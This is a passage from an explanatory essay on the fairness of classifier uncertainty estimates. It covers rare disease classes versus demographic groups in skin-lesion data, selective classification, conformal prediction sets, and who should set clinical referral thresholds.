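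Acknowledging this difference need not greatly reduce trust in rare-class predictions. If the network has only two classes, the counts give 95% confidence for the dermatofibroma and 99.95% for the nevus, and a hospital with a 90% threshold would accept both. With HAM10000's seven classes, the uniform prior lowers confidence for the dermatofibroma to 78%, below that threshold, so Chen and colleagues' concern about the prior is reasonable, even if equal evidence is the wrong remedy.

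Other researchers use "fair" without meaning equal. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Variational Imbalanced Regression*, predict continuous quantities, such as a person's age from a photograph, using data in which most people are young adults. They want reliable uncertainty estimates especially for the under-represented ages, because accuracy is lower there. Their network uses information from people of similar ages, which is harder to do with skin lesions because their classes have no natural order.

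Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, call an uncertainty estimate fair if it matches the variation in real outcomes and hardly changes when developers retrain the model with slightly different settings. They point out that stability alone is not enough, because estimates that are always zero are perfectly stable.

### Classes and demographic groups

Unlike a patient's demographic group, a patient's class is what the classifier has to predict. A hospital knows a patient's age before it runs the classifier, so it can set a separate referral threshold for older patients. It can't set one for patients with dermatofibroma, because it doesn't yet know who they are. A threshold for patients whom the classifier labels as having dermatofibroma wouldn't apply to patients whose dermatofibroma it missed.

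UK law makes a similar distinction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Equality Act protects characteristics such as age, race, sex and disability. The list does not include having a condition that is rare in a training set, although some rare conditions may count as disabilities.

*Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of equal evidence to demographic groups. It defines a model as fair if its average uncertainty is the same for every group, and uses synthetic data to show that a model can pass this test while failing tests of equal predictions, and vice versa. A model that is correctly more uncertain about one group because it has less data on it would fail. But the paper also treats a gap in uncertainty as a diagnostic, since it can indicate that a group has too little data or noisier data.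 In that case the gap is a reason to collect more data, and forcing the scores to be equal would hide the gap.

Classes and groups overlap when a disease is much more common in one group than another. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) gives the class counts by age for a collection of about 25,000 skin images. The table shows four of the eight classes.

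| Class | Patients aged 60 or over | Patients under 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 2,600 | 9,958 |
| Melanoma | 2,593 | 1,844 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 546 | 82 |
| Dermatofibroma | 79 | 160 |

Squamous cell carcinoma is a rare class, and 87% of its images come from older patients, so a classifier that confidently misses it would mostly harm them. Dermatofibroma is rarer still, but two thirds of its images come from younger patients, so rare classes don't all affect the same group. Melanoma makes up about 24% of older patients' images and 13% of younger patients', so two lesions that look alike can have different probabilities of being melanoma depending on the patient's age. A classifier that gave both age groups the same uncertainty could not be calibrated within both.

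### Balancing patient groups

Mehta and colleagues tested whether methods that narrow performance gaps between patient groups also give good uncertainty estimates. On the skin images, they compared three networks: an ordinary one, one trained on equal numbers of images from each age group within each class, and one trained with Group-DRO, which gives more weight in the loss to the group on which the network performs worst. They then removed the most uncertain predictions step by step and tracked accuracy in each age group.

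With the ordinary network, the gap between the age groups started large and shrank as uncertain predictions were removed. Balancing the groups narrowed the initial gap but lowered accuracy for both. Removing uncertain predictions then raised overall accuracy but widened the gap, and for dermatofibroma, accuracy fell in one age group.

The results varied across the other two tasks. The task of outlining brain tumours grouped patients by whether their tumours were large or small. In one of the three regions measured, balancing again produced a gap that grew with filtering. In predicting patients' scores on two Alzheimer's tests, Group-DRO gave the best accuracy and the smallest gap between age groups, and filtering shrank that gap further. Narrowing performance gaps can therefore worsen uncertainty estimates, but does not always do so.

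Some of the damage from balancing the skin images may come from losing data. Only 52 of the training images of squamous cell carcinoma came from younger patients, so balancing the age groups cut that class from 522 images to 104. The training set shrank from 18,850 images to 8,332 by Mehta and colleagues' class counts, although they give a larger figure for the balanced set in their text. The dermatofibroma result is also fragile, because the test set had only 24 such images per age group.

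Falling accuracy on a rare class doesn't prove that the uncertainty score is bad. In the 10,000-case example, accuracy on rare cases falls from 60% to zero when the hospital removes all cases below 80% confidence, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

### How referring uncertain cases affects different groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that letting a classifier decline uncertain cases raised its average accuracy on five datasets but often widened the gaps in accuracy between groups. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the most confident half of cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the classifier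 declined more cases.

To check whether this was just a result of the groups' different starting points, they compared the real classifiers with a baseline that had the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, spread at random across groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the baseline on the worst group. Their mathematical analysis explains part of this difference by showing that whether declining cases helps a group depends largely on how accurate the classifier already is on that group.

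These groups each combine a class with another attribute, so the study is relevant to rare classes. For example, doctors often use a chest tube to drain pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. A network can learn to rely on the tube and then miss the disease in patients without one, who may still be undiagnosed. Everyone in this group has the disease, so a confident error on the group is also an error on the disease class.

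Jones and colleagues also trained networks with Group-DRO so that accuracy was similar across groups before the networks declined any cases. Declining uncertain cases then improved accuracy for every group. This suggests improving recognition of the worst group before declining uncertain cases, though doing so requires knowing the groups during training. Mehta and colleagues' dermatofibroma results show that this may not be enough for a very small class.

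Later results are more mixed. Rosenblatt and Witter found that declining uncertain predictions reduced errors but did not reduce imbalances in outcomes between demographic groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that track what students know. When the models declined about 20% of predictions, the rate was 19–22% for every gender, but it rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper does not consider this unfair, because it found no group for which the models declined more often than the difficulty of the predictions warranted.

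Making an uncertainty score less informative can make it more even across groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) proves that groups have equal answer rates at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group. A score that tracks errors will usually depend on group when some groups are harder to classify. Mixing random numbers into the score brings the groups' answer rates closer together, but it also lets more errors through.

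They used this random mixing as a baseline for three large image-and-text models, each with a threshold meant to answer 80% of cases. When they ranked bird photographs by the difference between the two highest class scores, the answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Ranking by the highest score alone cut this gap to 4 to 6 points and raised the error rate by about 2 points, a better tradeoff than random mixing gave. On everyday objects in six kinds of setting, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it was no better than random mixing. Reports of more equal uncertainty should therefore also include the change in error rates.

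Small groups may also have too little data to be assessed separately. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that declining to predict when confidence is low affects small subgroups most. Its method instead makes predictions for these subgroups that are consistent with the broader groups they belong to, and declines only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer.

### Equal coverage and unequal benefit

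Equal coverage may also be less fair in use than it looks. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave 600 people classification tasks, some with the help of sets of candidate labels and some without. The table compares ordinary sets with sets designed to have equal coverage across demographic groups. It shows the largest improvement in any group's odds of a right answer divided by the smallest, so 1 means all groups benefited equally.

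| Task | Groups | Ordinary sets | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a recording | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Raising coverage for a group that is hard to classify requires larger sets, and larger sets help people less. On the photographs, the largest difference in average set size between age groups grew from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead. Many of the effects for individual groups were not statistically significant, but the overall direction was the same in all three tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, used language models in place of human participants to test more methods and datasets. They also found that equal set sizes were associated with more equal benefits, while equal coverage often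 made benefits less equal.

These results concern groups, and separate thresholds work differently for classes. A separate threshold for an age group enlarges the sets of people in that group, but one for a rare class adds the rare label to other people's sets. In the 10,000-case example, patients with the rare disease get an average of 1.4 labels and everyone else gets 2.0, so most of the added uncertainty falls on the common class.

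### Which patients a clinician sees

Suppose the hospital in the example sends every case with confidence below 90% to a clinician, who always makes the right diagnosis. With the original probabilities, it refers the 100 patients with sign A. With the equal-mix probabilities (99.3% confidence for sign A and 71.3% for sign B), it refers the 9,900 patients with sign B instead.

| | Original probabilities | Equal-mix probabilities | Review everyone |
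|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Rare cases missed | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Common cases diagnosed as rare | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The equal-mix rule catches the 40 missed cases, but it requires 9,800 more reviews and accepts 40 false diagnoses with 99.3% confidence. Under this rule, clinicians also review patients with sign B first, although errors are much more common among patients with sign A. Each sign has 40 errors, so clinicians find one in every 2.5 reviews for sign A and one in about 248 for sign B. Reviewing the 100 patients with sign A as well would remove all the false diagnoses for 1% more work.

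The equal-mix rule is the cheapest of the three only if a missed case costs more than 245 reviews plus one false diagnosis, and if a false diagnosis costs less than 2.5 reviews. Few diseases are likely to meet both conditions, because a disease that is so costly to miss usually leads to treatment that costs more than two or three reviews. If a missed case costs more than 248 reviews, the hospital should normally review everyone. If it costs less, the hospital should review only the patients with sign A.

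Real clinicians make mistakes, which weakens the case for mass review. In the automation-bias experiment described earlier, clinicians working alone missed 39% of true conditions. At that rate, they would find about 24 of the 40 rare cases with sign B. If they also misdiagnosed 1% of the common cases with sign B as the rare disease, they would make 99 false diagnoses, more than the rare cases they found.

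### Who bears the costs and who should choose

With the original probabilities, the 40 patients whose disease the hospital misses bear most of the harm, and they don't know it. The equal-mix rule shifts the harm to the 40 patients who receive a false diagnosis and the 9,860 who wait for a review they turn out not to need. It also takes clinicians' time away from other patients.

Sargeant and colleagues describe similar harms in lending and criminal justice. Loan applicants from groups with little data are more likely to get uncertain predictions. If the lender withholds these predictions from its staff, the applicants face longer waits and depend more on the judgment of individual loan officers. Under UK law, a neutral threshold can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show the threshold is a proportionate way to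 achieve a legitimate aim. The organisation must also consider less harmful alternatives, such as recalibrating the model or setting thresholds by group.

They think that showing the prediction with a warning is easier to defend legally than withholding it, but they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. In the evidence they cite on lenders, most decisions to override a model either were no better than random or favoured applicants who were already advantaged. Medical review has an advantage because a biopsy can often settle a diagnosis, while a loan officer can't check today whether someone will default next year.

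*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could use uncertainty estimates to justify deferring decisions about people they would rather not serve. A short-staffed hospital may instead be tempted to set the uncertainty threshold so that few patients need review.

Developers should supply calibrated probabilities, along with the number of training examples and the error rate for each class. The hospital should then set the threshold together with clinicians, patients with rare conditions and patients with common ones, and publish how many reviews it is willing to carry out to find one missed case. Developers shouldn't make this choice themselves through a class weight or a Dirichlet prior, because they bear none of the consequences and few patients could tell that they had made it.
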